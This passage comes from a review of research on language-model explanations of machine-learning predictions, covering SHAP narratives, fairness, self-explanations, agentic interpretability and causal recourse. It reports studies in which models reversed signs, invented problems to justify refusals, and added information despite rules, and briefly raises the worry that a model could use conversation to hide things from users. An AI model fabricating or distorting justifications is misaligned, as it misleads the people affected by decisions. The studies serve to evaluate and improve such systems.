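| GPT-5 | 88.5 → 96.8% | 96.3 → 100% | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7 → 93.0% | 94.0 → 99.0% | 12 |

All five language models started with the same 100 narratives, yet their starting rank accuracy ranges from 84.7% to 91.2%, so they must have read the narratives differently. He and Martens checked the narratives that were still flagged and found that many were arguably correct but too vague to rank the features. For example, one factor might give a "slight" boost and the next a "minor" one. Having all five language models read each narrative and vote helped in most cases, and left the best version with one flagged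 narrative.

He and Martens didn't look for errors in the narratives that passed. The loop stops when the evaluator finds no errors, and the same evaluator gives the final score, so any error it misses doesn't appear in the results. The drop from 30 to 3 is strong evidence that detected errors can be repaired, but the number of remaining errors could be higher or lower than 3.

He and Martens also gave the loop an editor whose only job was to make the text flow better, and this undid most of the benefit. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 28 narratives were still flagged at the end, and rank accuracy fell from 90.5% to 86%. With Mistral Medium 3.1, 47 were flagged. The editor suggested grouping similar features together or reversing an influence to fit common sense, changes that make the text more plausible but less faithful. In the heart patient's narrative, it might move exercise up next to BMI because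 both relate to weight, which would push smoking from second place to third.

### Why language models reverse some signs

Sign errors are more common when the SHAP table contradicts common sense. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also reversed the signs in their tables, so that scoring goals seemed to hurt a football team's chances of winning a man-of-the-match award. The language models got at most 4% of the signs wrong when given correct tables, but with reversed tables they contradicted the table for 15 to 31% of the features, usually in the direction of common sense. In the repair study, one SHAP table showed that a lack of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the narrative presented it as a disadvantage.

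This is a serious weakness in an explanation tool. A surprising SHAP value may mean that the predictive model has learned something odd from its data, and a narrative that "corrects" the value hides the problem from the person best placed to object.

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (November 2026), Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens examined who is affected by such errors. They trained predictive models on four public datasets about credit, employment, school results and law school. From each dataset they took 100 people with an unfavourable outcome, such as a refused loan, and had five language models explain the outcome using the three features with the largest SHAP values. A sixth language model did the extraction, which was fully correct in 94 of the 100 narratives checked by hand.

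| Language model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

The two most expensive language models rank first and the two small ones last. In 86% of the sign errors, the narrative presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. The small language models made this error with more than half of all favourable features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 3%. In the credit data, for example, having no checking account improved an applicant's score, but GPT-4o-mini never described that correctly. An applicant who believed the narrative might open an account and lower their chances of approval.

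Van den Bulck and colleagues read the faulty narratives and found two causes. One is that the language model's built-in assumptions override the table. In the employment data, having 1 to 5 years of experience counted in favour of every employee who had it. In 37 of 39 cases, GPT-4o-mini wrote that it counted against them, on the grounds that longer experience "correlates with stability and commitment".

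The other cause is that the language model distorts the facts to justify the decision. For a third of the students, all three top features pointed towards passing, so nothing in the prompt seemed to explain the decision against them. Two of the language models then invented problems, telling students who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o-mini also sometimes misstated the data, telling employees who had received outside job offers that they "have had limited external offers".

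A person can get an unfavourable decision even when all the main features are in their favour, because the decision also depends on the threshold. Suppose the clinic called every score above 20 high risk. A 40-year-old non-smoker with average BMI and exercise would score 22 and be flagged, even though the average score is 30 and no feature raised theirs. The honest explanation would be that the threshold is low. To get enough unfavourable decisions to study, Van den Bulck and colleagues set the threshold in the school data at a 10% chance of failing. Their results may therefore overstate how often language models are asked to explain such decisions in practice.

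### Why the errors fall unequally

Neither cause requires the language model to treat groups differently. In the employment data, 53% of the women had 1 to 5 years of experience, compared with 26% of the men, so GPT-4o-mini's mistake about experience affected women more often. GPT-4o-mini got the sign of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men. The gap between younger and older employees was about as large.

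Van den Bulck and colleagues tested whether the group itself mattered by changing only the age in the prompt. When they presented young employees as older, accuracy barely changed (from 34% to 32%). Hiding age and sex from the language model therefore doesn't remove the differences in accuracy between groups, and it even made GPT-4o-mini invent more values for women and young employees. Using a more accurate language model does help, since all 19 of the significant differences came from the three cheaper models.

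Accurate narratives can still differ by race or gender. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the race of law school applicants, it told 38% of the non-white applicants and 12% of the white ones that race and gender had played no part in the decision. The statement was true, but the narratives were limited to 250 words, so including it left less room for the applicant's own record. Non-white applicants' narratives mentioned about 15% of the features outside the top three when the model was given their race and 28% when it was not. GPT-4.1 also used a less positive tone with students whom the prompt identified as boys.

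Hiding the group removed most of these differences in content and tone. Only the two most expensive language models showed no significant difference of any kind, and only when the group was hidden. The study used one prompt and 100 people per dataset, so it could have missed smaller differences. A bank that protects applicants' data by running a small language model on its own computers may give those applicants less accurate explanations.

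### Do lay readers notice?

These errors would matter less if readers caught them, but the fairness study didn't test whether they do. Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small scale in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*. They took 20 questions from real conversations about a credit model and a diabetes model, along with the original template answers, and had a GPT-4-generation language model write new answers from the same explanations. Nine AI experts and eleven laypeople rated both versions from 1 to 5.

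| Rating | Template | Language model | Difference due to chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, experts | 4.54 | 3.82 | Unlikely (p < 0.01) |
| Accuracy, laypeople | 3.59 | 3.79 | Quite possibly (p = 0.42) |
| Accuracy of SHAP answers, experts | 4.55 | 2.35 | Unlikely (p < 0.01) |
| Accuracy of SHAP answers, laypeople | 3.91 | 3.29 | Possibly (p = 0.09) |
| Usefulness, laypeople | 2.49 | 3.94 | Unlikely (p < 0.01) |

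In Feustel and colleagues' study, experts rated the language model's answers as much less accurate than the templates, while laypeople seem to have seen no clear difference. Feustel and colleagues report in their abstract that laypeople rated the language model's answers as more accurate, but the difference is so small that it could easily be due to chance. For SHAP answers, laypeople rated the templates as more accurate on average.

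The SHAP answers were known to contain sign errors. The system had flipped its bar charts so that positive bars always stood for a good result, but the language model sometimes used the usual meaning despite instructions about the change. Laypeople rated these answers lower for accuracy but still preferred them to the templates.

The ratings are unreliable. On a scale where 1 is full agreement between raters and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement about accuracy was 0.02 among the three most consistent experts and 0.04 among the three most consistent laypeople. The laypeople were also acquaintances of the researchers, and some of the SHAP charts failed to display. In one respect the task was easier than real use, because raters were shown the original explanation and told to count anything beyond it as wrong. A heart patient who reads that low exercise lowers the risk would not have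 the original explanation to check that claim against.

### Questions that no tool result covers

In the cases so far, the data given to the language model contained the correct answer. But patients also ask questions that the tools can't answer, such as "How often is this score wrong for people like me?" If the chatbot has no function to check this, it should say that it doesn't know. The language model may instead make up a plausible answer, such as that models like this are usually about 85% accurate.

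None of the standard public benchmarks tests exactly this situation, but one measures a related habit, answering wrongly instead of declining. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions, in November 2025. A language model gains a point for a correct answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets zero for declining. At launch, the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right.

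The benchmark also yields a guessing rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate. It is the share of questions a language model gets wrong out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, the rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%.

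A language model with a low guessing rate can still give more wrong answers than one with a high rate. A model that knows 90 answers out of 100 and guesses half of the rest makes 5 errors, while one that knows 20 and guesses 11% of the rest makes about 9. In an earlier listing by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest guessing rate (1%), while GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score.

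The figures also may not predict how well an explanation chatbot behaves, because they come from questions about facts in the world, which a language model either remembers or doesn't. The heart patient's chatbot has to recognize when a question lies outside what its tools returned, often several turns into a conversation and under instructions to use only those results. Those instructions may be enough to keep a language model that often guesses at obscure facts to the data, while one that rarely guesses may still misread a SHAP table. Developers have to test the actual chatbot with questions that its tools can't answer.

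### When the chatbot explains its own answer

A clinic could also skip the separate predictive model, give the patient's record to a language model, and ask whether the risk is high and why. The reasons it gave would be a self-explanation, with no SHAP table to check them against. Matton found that such reasons can leave out the influence of social bias.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that self-explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection, and that asking for one may change the answer. It also criticises the usual tests of faithfulness, many of which remove the words listed as important in the explanation and check whether the prediction changes. A language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so a single change may be random variation. The tests would have to repeat each question many times.

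Researchers can also ask the language model what would have changed its answer. Suppose it rates a patient "high risk" and replies that the patient would be low risk as a non-smoker. The researcher changes the record to "non-smoker" and submits it again. If the answer is still "high risk", the explanation was unfaithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses this test, and also measures how small the change is and whether it involves the evidence that people consider decisive.

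*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more practical standard: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the language model will answer related questions. The observer makes predictions with and without the explanation, and any improvement counts in the explanation's favour. The paper concludes that self-explanations improve these predictions. This standard is close to what a user needs, but it is looser than Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, because a text can help with predictions without describing how the model reached its answer.

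A model's explanations may only slightly help human observers predict its answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no general knowledge question and GPT-4's answer. The volunteers predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question, then saw its explanation and predicted again. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

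The volunteers' notes show that they did well when the explanation gave a rule that also answered the new question, and struggled when the new question changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Sometimes a convincing detail misled them. In one case, the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer who had first predicted correctly switched to a wrong answer about police officers.

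When language models took the volunteers' place, the same kind of explanation helped them far more, raising accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But the language model's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, and with two possible answers, random guesses would match half the time. A large gain for language models is therefore poor evidence that people will benefit.

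### Agentic interpretability and its critics

People might learn more from a language model that teaches them than from one that gives a single explanation. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes this kind of teaching, which it calls agentic interpretability. The language model talks with a person over several turns, keeps track of what they know and misunderstand, and offers help without being asked. The person, in turn, should form a better picture of how the language model works. Kim and colleagues compare the language model to a good teacher, who judges a lesson by what the student has understood.

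The most serious objection is that a language model could use the conversation to hide something from the user, which becomes easier the more information it has about them. Kim and colleagues accept much of this. For high-stakes uses, they recommend methods that inspect a language model's internal workings, because a conversation may miss important behaviour. They also suggest that researchers could question a language model while altering parts of its internal computation, and look for contradictions between its answers and the observed effects.

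A conversation also leaves no shared result for others to examine, unlike a SHAP chart, which looks the same to everyone. Kim and colleagues suggest ending each conversation with a written summary that people can discuss. But the language model writes the summary, so it can contain the same errors as the conversation.

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that each person's questions shape the explanation, so two people may come away with different accounts of the same system. This makes it hard to reproduce results or compare systems fairly. They add that fluent reasons may not reflect the computation behind an answer, and that a language model describing its own limits may introduce new mistakes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation is difficult and propose two approaches: using language models as stand-ins for users where appropriate,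 and measuring whether people do better at a real task. Hong and Roth's results give reason to doubt the stand-ins, which leaves the second approach, testing real people.

Most of these objections are weaker for a chatbot that explains a separate predictive model, because people can check its figures against that model. But the explanation still depends on what the person asks. A patient who asks only why their score is high may hear mostly about BMI and never learn that quitting smoking alone would bring the score below 50.

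## Can a conversation add the causes and context that explanation methods leave out?

Quitting smoking lowers the heart patient's score from 59 to 47 only if nothing else changes. If the patient gains two BMI points after quitting, the score falls only to 51, which the model still rates as high risk. A what-if query leaves out this weight gain because the software has no information about how quitting affects weight.

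A patient who asks "Would it help to quit?" could mean more than one thing, and each meaning needs a different kind of evidence:

| Question | What can answer it | Answer for the heart patient |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model give this score? | SHAP | Smoking accounts for 9 of the 29 points above average |
| What would change the score? | Counterfactuals and what-if queries | Quitting gives 47, if nothing else changes |
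| What would change my health? | Evidence about causes, such as medical studies | Not in the model |

SHAP and ordinary counterfactuals can't show what causes heart disease, because a model can use anything that tends to accompany the disease as a predictor, whether or not it is a cause.

People easily mix these questions up. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third group also got a counterfactual for each of nine factors, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

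People who saw counterfactuals were more willing to recommend acting on the factors, including the office plant. But compared with the group that saw only the prediction, they didn't think the factors predicted salary any better. So the counterfactuals seem to have made the factors look like causes. The effect was fairly small, but it appeared again in a second experiment with 271 people.

### What happens when a person acts

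Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, deal with side effects such as weight gain by adding a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, one per feature, that describe how each feature depends on the others and on influences nobody recorded. An action is an intervention, which sets one feature to a new value and lets the equations carry the effects to the rest. A feature that the person doesn't change directly then becomes

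$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + f_i(\text{causes}^{\text{new}}) - f_i(\text{causes}^{\text{old}})$$

where *f* is the part of the feature's equation that depends on its causes. Suppose the equation for BMI subtracts 2 for smokers. For the heart patient, that term is −2 before quitting and 0 afterwards, so the new BMI is 33 + 0 − (−2) = 35 and the score is 51. To get below 50, the patient could quit and also exercise for one more hour a week, which gives 49.5.

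Side effects can also make a goal easier to reach. In an example by Karimi and colleagues, a bank approves a loan if salary plus five times savings comes to $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 saved. People in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise also increases savings.

| | Salary | Savings | Salary + 5 × savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
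| Counterfactual: more savings | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |
| Counterfactual: higher salary | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
| Raise, including its effect on savings | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |

An ordinary counterfactual specifies a raise of $25,000, when $10,000 would be enough. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, acting on a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce the record it describes only if the changed features don't affect any others.

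Karimi and colleagues also tried the causal method on 50 people whom a model had rated as poor credit risks. Ordinary counterfactuals required 39% more effort on average than the causal method with one type of model and 65% more with another, where effort means the size of each change relative to the feature's range. For one 32-year-old man, the ordinary advice was to wait six years. The causal method advised him to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. They estimated the method's equations by fitting straight lines to the data, so the savings in effort are real only if those equations are right.

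The main obstacle to using the method in a chatbot is that it requires knowing which features affect which, and by how much. It also assumes that no hidden factor influences several features at once. A typical explanation chatbot has functions for querying the predictive model, which doesn't contain this causal information. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) notes that researchers have to infer the causal model from data and further assumptions, so the resulting advice works only with some probability.

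### A better score without better health

Even a perfect account of how the features affect one another can lead to bad advice if the only goal is a lower score. Suppose the heart-risk model also adds 6 points for taking blood-pressure medicine, because people who take it have heart disease more often. The patient takes the medicine and has quit smoking without gaining weight, so the score is 47 + 6 = 53, which is high. Stopping the medicine would bring it back to 47.

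A counterfactual search would easily find this change, since it is a single yes-or-no switch. But the patient's blood pressure might rise, increasing the real risk of heart disease. The score wouldn't reflect that rise because blood pressure isn't one of the model's inputs.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes "acceptance", a better result from the model, from "improvement", a better real state. In its example, a hospital screens visitors with a model that predicts Covid infection partly from symptoms. Cough drops may get an infected visitor admitted by suppressing a symptom, but they don't cure the infection. The method therefore recommends only actions that affect the real outcome, such as vaccination.

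The researchers tested this on simulated data, where the true causes are known. In one simulation, a model judged programmers' skill partly by their activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. Ordinary counterfactuals and the method of Karimi and colleagues recommended only more GitHub activity, which almost never made anyone a better programmer. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or work experience. That takes more effort, but the benefit was more likely to hold when the researchers replaced the model with another of similar accuracy.

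The same problem arises when people apply for credit. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. If many applicants do this, the score predicts repayment less well, the lender retrains the model, and the advice stops working. They propose training the model and planning the recommendations together, but this still assumes that someone knows the causal links.

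The chatbot should still report the 6 points for medicine when a patient asks why the score is high, but leave them out when the patient asks what to do. König and colleagues distinguish people who want to act from people who want to contest a decision, and those who want to contest it need to know what the model did. A patient who learns that the model adds points for treatment has a good reason to object. Fixed rules can block advice to stop a medicine if someone has anticipated the case.

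### What a language model can add, and what it can get wrong

A language model's training text covers some of the missing knowledge, such as weight gain after quitting and the purpose of blood-pressure medicine, while the predictive model has only columns of numbers. The chatbot can also ask the patient about circumstances the columns leave out, such as whether they gained weight the last time they quit.

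Some evidence suggests that this causal knowledge is useful but patchy. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) tested how well language models rule out causal links between variables. On one set of networks with known links, about 96% of the links the models ruled out were absent, but the models ruled out only about 42% of all the absent links. Even if the patient knows that a link exists, they still don't know how large the effect is.

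The chatbot can partly get around this by using the language model to suggest a side effect and the predictive model to calculate its consequences. Each BMI point adds 2 to the score, so after quitting, the patient stays below 50 if their BMI rises by less than 1.5. The chatbot can tell the patient this without predicting how much weight they will gain.

The danger is that a causal explanation can be true but misdescribe how the model made its prediction. For example, a chatbot might say, "Your score is high because smoking damages your arteries." Smoking does damage arteries, but the model contains nothing about them. It would add the same 12 points if smoking were harmless and merely common among people with heart disease. The studies of sign errors also found that language models sometimes override an unexpected SHAP value.

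In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) built software that sends SHAP results to GPT-4o along with descriptions of the features and the model's purpose. They tried it on a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests, age and sex. For one patient, GPT-4o correctly wrote that a high level of the enzyme GGT had raised the prediction, and added that the high level was "possibly due to alcohol use". Drinking can raise GGT, but the model had no data on alcohol. A patient who doesn't drink might wrongly conclude that the model had mistaken them for a drinker, and dismiss a valid warning.

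General knowledge is also a poor substitute for an explanation method. In *Mind the XAI Gap*, Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues (2025) used fitness-tracker data to classify people's records as showing positive or negative well-being. They gave two small language models a person's data and the classification, and asked which features had mattered most. They then compared the models' answers with those of LIME, an explanation method, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

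| | Llama 3 (8B) | Mistral (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| No example of a LIME explanation | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| One example | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Several examples | 0.92 | 0.74 |

Without an example, the language models' rankings bore almost no relation to LIME's, even though exercise and sleep are familiar subjects. Examples improved the match a lot, but that may not mean the models identified what mattered for each person. If LIME's rankings vary little from person to person, copying the example would also score well. The test covered only 20 records, and larger language models might do better.

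### Does the added context help people?

Studies of these systems have mostly measured whether the text seems clear. Dwiyanti and colleagues showed five laypeople and two doctors a SHAP chart alone, the chart with a generic text, and the chart with a text that used the added context. Participants rated five statements from 1 to 5, including one about whether the explanation was easy to understand.

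| Average rating | Chart only | Chart and generic text | Chart and contextual text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople (5) | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Doctors (2) | 3.25 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

For laypeople, adding text made a bigger difference than adding context to that text, and even the version with context scored only slightly above the midpoint. The doctors could already read the chart and wanted shorter texts. These averages come from seven people, so they are only a rough indication. Nobody checked whether the participants understood the model or whether they thought alcohol had factored into its prediction.

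Paraschou and colleagues ran a larger study with 56 people, 39 of them from science and engineering. First, 25 people rated a LIME chart and 31 rated a text by Llama 3, on a scale from −3 to 3. The text scored 0.46 for practical qualities such as clarity and efficiency, and the chart scored 0.17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Then everyone saw both, and the gap grew much wider, with the text at 1.00 and the chart at −0.16.

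The wider gap shows that people prefer the text when they can compare it with a chart. But a patient using a chatbot normally sees only one explanation, which is closer to the first comparison. The study also compared text with a chart, so it can't show whether causes and context made the text better. Like Dwiyanti and colleagues, Paraschou and colleagues didn't test understanding.

*NEURON* reports a large advantage for contextual explanations, but no people rated them. The system predicts whether patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital, and its narratives combine SHAP values with clinical guidelines and the patient's notes. A second language model scored these narratives and a plain-text version of the SHAP results from 0 to 1, over 30 runs.

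| Grade from the language model | SHAP as text | Narrative with context |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Sensemaking | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average ("human-aligned" score) | 0.558 | 0.807 |

The context made the text seem more sensible and useful, but hardly more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg warned about this kind of increase in plausibility without a matching increase in faithfulness. The name "human-aligned" is also misleading, because it describes what the grader was asked to judge, not who did the judging. A study with clinicians is still planned.

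### Showing where each statement comes from

A chatbot could keep the benefits of general knowledge and reduce the confusion by labelling each part of its answer. If the heart patient asked whether quitting would help, the answer might look like this:

| Answer | Source |
|---|---|
| Your score is 59. If you stopped smoking and nothing else changed, it would be 47. | The heart-risk model |
| If your BMI also rose by 1.5 points or more, your score would still count as high. | The heart-risk model, with an assumed weight gain |
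| Many people gain some weight after they quit. | General knowledge |
| Quitting lowers the risk of heart disease, even if this score stays high. | General medical knowledge |
| We can't tell how much your own risk would fall. | Neither source covers this |

The fourth line matters most for the patient's health. Without it, a patient who expects to gain weight could read a score of 51 as a reason to keep smoking.

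The software should attach the labels, since a language model can mislabel a statement. Templates like those of Barbu and colleagues could display the predictive model's results in one place and the language model's comments in another. *NEURON* partly does this. It puts the predictive model's main drivers, the patient's values, medical terminology, clinical knowledge and the patient's notes in separate sections, and ordinary code writes the first two.

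But its narratives end with a paragraph that combines everything. In the published example, it attributes the patient's low blood oxygen to a probable fluid build-up in the lungs and recommends closer monitoring, without indicating which statements came from the predictive model. The language model also added outside information despite explicit rules against it. A smaller language model sometimes reported that a patient was receiving two heart drugs when the data showed they weren't.

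The best evidence that labels could work comes from Tešić and Hahn's second experiment. Half of the participants read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor correlated with a higher salary doesn't necessarily cause one. Among people who saw counterfactuals, the note reduced willingness to recommend acting on the factors to about the level of those who saw only the prediction.

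That note was a general warning, repeated before the questions on each factor. It would be harder for a chatbot's labels to help people tell apart two kinds of statement in the same answer, possibly many turns into a conversation. The participants were also judging familiar influences on salary. A heart patient may know too little about medicine to recognise which of the model's factors are causes, and so may depend more on the label.

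## Do the explanations lead to actions people can take?

The heart patient has learned that quitting smoking would lower the score from 59 to 47. An explanation like this is actionable if it lets the person identify and carry out feasible steps that change the result. Researchers can look for that at four levels, each harder to measure than the one before:

| Level | Heart patient | Evidence needed |
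|---|---|---|
| Feels able to act | Believes they know how to lower the score | A questionnaire |
| Finds a step | Works out, with the chatbot, that quitting would be enough | A task with a right answer |
| Takes the step | Quits smoking | Follow-up over weeks or months |
| The step works | Gets a score below 50, and ideally a healthier heart | A new score and a medical check |

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. A patient may feel well advised but choose a change that doesn't affect the model's prediction, or find the right change but never make it.

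Most studies measure only the first two levels. Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, distinguish perceived actionability from "actual actionability", meaning which explanations people use in realistic situations to change an outcome. To validate their tool, they showed people pairs of explanations and asked which was more actionable. They measured perceived actionability because actual actionability is much harder to study.

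### A chatbot designed to give advice

In *Show Me How*, Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025) built a chatbot that turns counterfactuals into advice about heart disease. Its predictive model is a neural network trained on US health survey data from 319,796 people. It gives a risk score of up to 100, and scores below 50 count as low. Its accuracy of 91.4% is weak evidence that it predicts well, because most people in such a survey don't have heart disease and a model that never flagged anyone would also be right most of the time. GPT-4-Turbo runs the conversation and calls the other programs.

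Bhattacharya and colleagues first wrote general guidelines for such systems and then built the chatbot to follow them. If the heart patient asked how to lower their risk, a system that followed the guidelines would work like this:

1. Before the conversation starts, the prompt gives the language model a data dictionary, which explains each feature, its units and its possible values. The prompt also includes the patient's own record.
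2. A moderation check screens every message for harmful content and for attempts to manipulate the language model. If it finds either, the chatbot sends a standard reply.
3. The language model calls the predictive model and a counterfactual generator. The generator can change only features that patients can influence, so it might suggest a lower BMI but never a younger age.
4. Fixed rules remove absurd advice. For example, a generator might tell a young, overweight patient to exercise less because that happens to lower the score.
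5. A language model acting as a judge compares the remaining recommendations with the patient's record and picks the most suitable one.
6. If the patient replies that a step is impossible, the chatbot looks for another.

The limit on features doesn't make the fixed rules unnecessary, because stopping a blood-pressure medicine is also a change that patients can make.

Clinical guidelines can supply some of these rules. *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence* describes a system that helps clinicians choose between two kinds of breathing support. Guideline rules restrict what its counterfactual model may recommend. *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models* uses guidelines more loosely. It connects a language model to QRisk3, an established heart-risk score, and lets the model consult the British guidelines on heart disease,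 but the model's advice isn't guaranteed to follow them.

### What 34 people did with it

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the chatbot online with 34 adults, recruited mainly from heart-disease groups on Facebook and Reddit and from a Pilates studio in Leuven. Their average age was 28. Fourteen were novices with little or no experience of chatbots, and 20 were "informed" users who had used chatbots but had no technical knowledge of AI. Each participant played a patient from the test data and completed three tasks.

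| Task | Completed it | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Justification: find the main reasons for the risk score | 28 of 34 (82%) | 2 minutes |
| How-to: find ways to lower the risk | 32 of 34 (94%) | 3 minutes |
| What-if: find out what a particular change would do | 30 of 34 (88%) | 2 minutes |

So nearly everyone could find a step with the chatbot's help, but that is a fairly easy test because the chatbot recommends steps to anyone who asks.

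Informed users scored about 19% higher on the tasks than novices (p = .006). The test result implies that a randomly chosen informed user would outscore a randomly chosen novice about 78% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Informed users also felt more able to act and rated their understanding higher, but both differences could be due to chance (p = .087 and .064). Novices trusted the system about 3% more, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = .586).

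The two groups also used the chatbot differently. Informed users asked more follow-up questions, and one asked about a ballpoint pen to see whether the chatbot would go off topic. Novices often just thanked it. Of the informed users, 13 of 20 (65%) used the visual explanations to check the recommendations, compared with 4 of 14 novices (about 29%). If the groups didn't really differ, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Bhattacharya and colleagues suspect that novices relied on the chatbot too much, but they didn't measure this. They also found no made-up or harmful answers in the conversations, so there was little bad advice for a sceptical user to catch.

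Four people in a pilot asked for suggested opening questions, but only 4 of the 34 participants later used them. This small result suggests that features people request in interviews may get little use.

Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that their chatbot was effective "in improving actionable recommendations". The study can't show an improvement because every participant used the same chatbot. Participants might have done just as well with a printed list of counterfactuals, and the researchers themselves call for a study with that comparison.

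The difference between novices and informed users is also hard to interpret, because experience with chatbots wasn't assigned at random and the informed users may have been younger or better at online tasks in general. Randomly assigning some participants to a short training session would be a better test of whether experience helps.

The participants were playing the role of someone else, and nobody followed up with them afterwards. The study's closest evidence that anyone took action is one novice's comment that they would try to follow the instructions to manage their health better.

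### Would plain counterfactuals have worked as well?

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared a chatbot's advice with plain counterfactuals. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) has a similar design, giving 42 professionals either a chatbot or written questions and answers about the same explanations. But they were forecasting bike demand, so the experiment doesn't test whether a chatbot helps people act.

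Experiments without a chatbot show that plain counterfactuals have a weakness that conversation might fix. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025), participants acted as career counsellors for students whom an algorithm had turned down for an internship. The participants had to choose courses that would get each student accepted on reapplying, in as few semesters as possible.

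Each rejection letter contained either a counterfactual or reason codes, which list the features that counted most. Participants also had a timetable of courses, which was not among the algorithm's inputs. In some cases the counterfactual's recommendations fitted the timetable, but in others following them would take longer than necessary.

Students got accepted about equally often whether the letter gave a counterfactual or reason codes. But when the timetable clashed with the recommendation, students got accepted later with the counterfactual. Most participants who received a counterfactual focused on getting the student accepted, while those who received reason codes more often also considered speed. In another experiment, students got accepted more often with two counterfactuals than with reason codes, but still later when the timetable clashed with the recommendation.

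The heart patient could have the same problem. "Stop smoking" is clear, but a patient who has failed to quit several times may need to know that a BMI of 28 would also be enough.

Participants liked reason codes least in every experiment, even though reason codes led to the fastest plans when the timetable clashed. This is a problem for studies that rely on ratings, because people can prefer explanations that help them less. For example, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), with about 200 participants, found that people were most satisfied with counterfactuals they considered feasible and trustworthy, but a plan can seem feasible and still be slower than another.

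Designers also can't assume that people want the smallest change. In a pilot with 20 crowd workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that participants preferred the closest counterfactual in only 64% of cases.

A chatbot could ask people what they are able to change. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) proposes that people state which features they can't change, and rank the rest, before the software searches for a recommendation. They could then refine their answers after seeing the result. If the heart patient had a bad knee and ruled out more exercise, the search would still find quitting smoking or a BMI of 28. The approach depends on people answering truthfully and knowing what they can manage. Being able to ask these questions is probably the best argument for giving this kind of advice in a conversation,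 but nobody seems to have tested whether a chatbot that asks them gets people better results.

### Does the recommended step work?

If a chatbot takes its advice from a counterfactual generator, software can check the new score by running the predictive model again. This check doesn't cover the side effects that causal recourse tries to include. Bad advice is more likely when a language model generates the advice itself from the reasons for a decision.

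*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested 20 language models on this task. The models explained refusals by seven rule-based systems, including US rules for food assistance, student aid and public housing. These rules were fixed, unlike predictive models trained on data, but a lender that combines a credit score with separate eligibility conditions could run into the same problem.

In one case, a family applying for public housing had more than $100,000 in assets and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a refusal. A language model correctly explained that the family's assets were over the limit, but if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would be refused again because of the home.

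Arunkumar V calls the missing property recourse validity (RV):

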